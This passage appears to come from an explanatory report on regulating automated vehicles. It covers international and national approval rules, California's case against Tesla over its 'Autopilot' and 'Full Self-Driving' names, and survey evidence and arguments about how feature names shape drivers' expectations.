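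EU law calls a vehicle "fully automated" if it is designed to move without a driver's supervision, even if it can do so only in a limited domain. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets approval rules for these vehicles. As first issued, it covered vehicles in a predefined area or on a predefined route, and automated valet parking.

| Law | Its term for a driverless vehicle | Status in early December 2026 |
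|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2024 Act | Vehicle that satisfies the self-driving test | Authorisation scheme not yet in force |
| California vehicle code | Autonomous vehicle | In force |
| Germany, 2021 law | Vehicle with an autonomous driving function | In force |
| Texas, 2025 law | Automated motor vehicle | In force |
| EU regulation 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicle | In force, with a consolidated text from March 2026 |

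A Level 4 car can qualify under every one of these laws. None of them requires a car to be able to drive everywhere.

### International rules and American federal law

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation on automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that these systems must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The regulation sets no numerical threshold for this. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's review of the draft, quotes the rule that a system's driving "shall not cause a collision" but finds no measurable thresholds.

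Manufacturers must instead make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They must describe the operating domain, including its geography, road types, weather and lighting. They must also get independent audits, monitor their vehicles in use and report safety problems to the authorities.

This suits a technology still changing, because regulators don't have to choose a sensor or a test that soon becomes outdated. It also makes approval depend on how well regulators can judge the argument. A safety case can't cover a danger nobody has thought of, so monitoring after approval matters as much as the case itself.

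The global regulation falls under a 1998 agreement whose members, including the United States and China, each decide whether to put it into national law. A companion text, provisionally numbered UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals under a 1958 agreement. According to a United Nations notice (2026), it will be adopted unless more than a fifth of those countries object within six months of 30 July 2026, so it remains a draft until the end of January 2027. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) also gives that month as the expected date for the rules to take effect.

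China has gone further with its standard for Levels 3 and 4, published on 30 July. It will apply to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types a year later. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, reports that a Level 3 system must be able to change lanes on its way to a safe stop if the person doesn't take over. SAE allows a Level 3 car to stop in its lane, or to leave the fallback entirely to the person. A Chinese Level 3 car will therefore have to do part of what SAE requires only at Level 4.

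According to Sidley, the UN text doesn't change American law by itself, and the United States almost certainly won't copy it into its regulations. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and federal safety standards have to be specific and objective, which a safety case is not.

In February 2026 Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand the federal regulator's authority over automated vehicles and aims to replace differing state rules with a clearer federal framework. Depending on its final wording, the bill could limit California's power to issue orders like the one in November. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports that in June the Department of Transportation proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars. This would help vehicles such as Tesla's Cybercab. In July the government was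 also developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

### California's case against Tesla

The DMV also licenses carmakers and dealers, which gave it power over Tesla's advertising. It accused Tesla of using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" to suggest that its cars could drive themselves. It also objected to Tesla's description, used since May 2021, of a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV dates its accusations to November 2023, though press reports date the first charges to 2022.

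Tesla's two main defences were that it had told customers many times that they must supervise the system, and that "capability" meant something the cars would be able to do after future software updates. Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reports that the judge, Juliet Cox, refused to dismiss the case before the DMV had presented its evidence.

The second defence is weaker now that Musk has conceded that older Teslas can't run the unsupervised system. Software updates alone won't give the owners of those cars full self-driving, even as Tesla interprets the name.

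After a five-day hearing in July 2025, the judge found both names misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV accepted her findings in December but reduced the penalty, as it explains in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension, so Tesla's factory could keep operating. It gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended for 30 days.

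Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not suspend the company. Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) the department accepted that the new name made the need for a driver clear. Tesla could therefore keep "Full Self-Driving" in the name, even though "Supervised" contradicts it.

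Tesla is also trying to overturn the decision in California's Superior Court. KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026) quotes Tesla's argument that nobody could buy or use either feature without seeing repeated statements that it did not make the car autonomous. Tesla also says the DMV called no consumers as witnesses and relied almost entirely on one law professor. According to ArcaMax, the company wants the right to use both original names again.

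Tesla's customers have had less success than the state. Some California buyers claim Tesla misled them by stating that every car sold since October 2016 had the hardware needed for full self-driving. In October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that they couldn't sue together as a class, because they couldn't show that every buyer had seen the statement. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the court didn't decide whether the statement was false, and that the case continues.

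The two results are compatible because the DMV had to show that the advertising was misleading, while a class of buyers had to show that they all had the same experience of it. A regulator is therefore much better placed than customers to challenge a name, particularly one that people may have learned from the news, a friend or a showroom.

### Restricting the words themselves

California passed a more specific law in 2022, which took effect in 2023. It prohibits carmakers and dealers from naming or describing a Level 2 feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to believe the feature makes the car autonomous. It also requires them to give buyers a separate notice of what the feature does and its limits. The first accusations against Tesla predate this law, so the DMV began its case under more general rules on misleading advertising.

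The British Act creates two criminal offences. The first lets ministers reserve words and symbols for authorised vehicles, and businesses that use them to promote any other vehicle to consumers will commit an offence. In 2025 the government consulted on a list that included "self-driving" and "driverless". The second offence covers any marketing likely to confuse people about whether a car can drive itself safely and legally without being monitored. If "self-driving" is on the list, Tesla probably couldn't keep using the name "Full Self-Driving" by adding "(Supervised)", because the first offence depends on whether the car is authorised.

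Reuters reported that China's industry ministry called in carmakers in April 2025 and told them not to advertise driver assistance as "autonomous driving" or "smart driving". A few weeks earlier, three people had died in a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance shortly before it crashed. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China's standards for Levels 3 and 4 are to include stronger requirements for training and informing users, to prevent misuse.

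European governments had another way to pressure Tesla, because it needed their approval to sell its supervised system. The Dutch regulator approved a more restricted version in April 2026 and stated that a vehicle using it "is not self-driving". *Tesla nennt FSD in Europa jetzt „Assisted Driving“* (Schock, 2026) reports that Germany's transport minister called the name misleading. *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in October Tesla changed the name to "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites and kept the old one on its American website.

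EU-wide approval requires a qualified majority of member states. The European road-safety group ETSC expects a vote as early as 15 December, according to its *Q&A* (2026). Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that France has decided to vote in favour.

### What drivers infer from a name

In 2019 Teoh of IIHS published a survey of just over 2,000 American drivers. Each answered questions about two of five names for Level 2 systems, without being told which carmaker used them. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it, compared with 33 per cent or fewer for each of the other names, which included "Super Cruise" and "ProPILOT Assist". Six per cent thought it would be all right to take a nap with Autopilot on, about twice the share for the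 other names.

About 800 people answered for each name, so a gap of 15 percentage points is much too large to be chance. But the word alone may not have caused the gap, because many of them had probably heard of Tesla's Autopilot in the news and knew little about the rest. The survey also measured what people believed about a name, not what they did in a car, and it didn't test "Full Self-Driving".

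An experiment published by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety in 2020 avoided the problem of familiar brands by using invented names. Some drivers learned about a real system under the name "AutonoDrive", and others learned about the same system under the name "DriveAssist". In the AutonoDrive group, 42 per cent said the name had made them think the system could do more than it really could, compared with 11 per cent in the DriveAssist group. But the AutonoDrive introduction also stressed what the system could do, while the DriveAssist introduction stressed its limits, so the experiment is better evidence about a whole sales pitch than about a name.

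Regular users' views of what these systems can do may depend less on the name. In 2022, IIHS asked about 600 of them whether they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. Fifty-three per cent of Super Cruise users said yes, as did 42 per cent of Autopilot users and 12 per cent of ProPILOT Assist users. "Super Cruise" sounds more modest than "Autopilot", but the system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, which probably influenced their answers more than the name did.

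Tesla's name change in Europe offers a better test, since Schock found no confirmed software change accompanying it. Tesla could compare how often its cars warned inattentive drivers before and after October. New customers would be the more useful group, because drivers who knew the old name might not change their habits.

### Arguments over strict naming

The best reason to regulate names is that some people see the name but never the warnings. Tesla can show a buyer a page of conditions, but someone who borrows the car or buys it second-hand may know only the system's name. Other road users, who didn't agree to any conditions, share the risk of a driver's misunderstanding.

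A more modest name also seems cheap to adopt. Tesla changed its European websites without withdrawing the product. The company may lose some sales, but if people pay $99 a month partly because they think the car drives itself, a rule against misleading names ought to prevent those sales.

Tesla has a fair point about the missing consumers. A regulator that wants to ban a name should be able to show that ordinary people misunderstand it, and a well-designed survey would be stronger evidence than one professor's opinion. But the state shouldn't have to produce someone the name deceived, because the clearest examples might be people who crashed.

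A more serious objection is that changing the name may do little for safety. In the test-track study by Victor and colleagues, some people hit an obstacle despite knowing the system's limits, and no brand name had misled them. After a month without an error, a driver may trust "Assisted Driving" as much as "Full Self-Driving". If so, regulators should care more about how the car keeps drivers attentive than about its name, and a bland name could make them complacent. But this evidence also weakens Tesla's defence, because if a careful explanation doesn't stop people from expecting too much, repeated disclosures are a weak remedy for a name that encourages them to.

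There is also a practical dispute about how to write the rule. A list of reserved words is easy for companies to follow and for courts to apply, but a list of "self-driving" and its synonyms would not cover "Autopilot" or "Super Cruise". California's reasonable-person test can cover any new name, but applying it involves a long argument about what reasonable people believe. The Tesla case took more than two years even by the DMV's own dates. Britain's combination of a list and a general offence looks better than either alone.

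A rule can also be too strict. SAE advises against using "autonomous" and "self-driving" altogether, but a law that followed this advice would stop Waymo from using "autonomous" for cars that California's vehicle code calls autonomous. A blind passenger needs to know whether a car requires a driver, and these words can convey that if companies may use them only for cars that don't. Reserving the words for cars that have passed a legal test would make them more informative.

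The meaning of "full" would still be unclear. A British carmaker could advertise a self-driving feature that works only on motorways in daylight. The authorisation would record those limits, but buyers rarely read authorisations. An advertisement that omitted the limits might count as confusing, though a court would have to decide. Lawmakers could settle this by requiring the operating domain to appear beside the feature's name. California already makes sellers explain the limits of Level 2 features, and buyers have just as much need to know where a driverless feature stops working.
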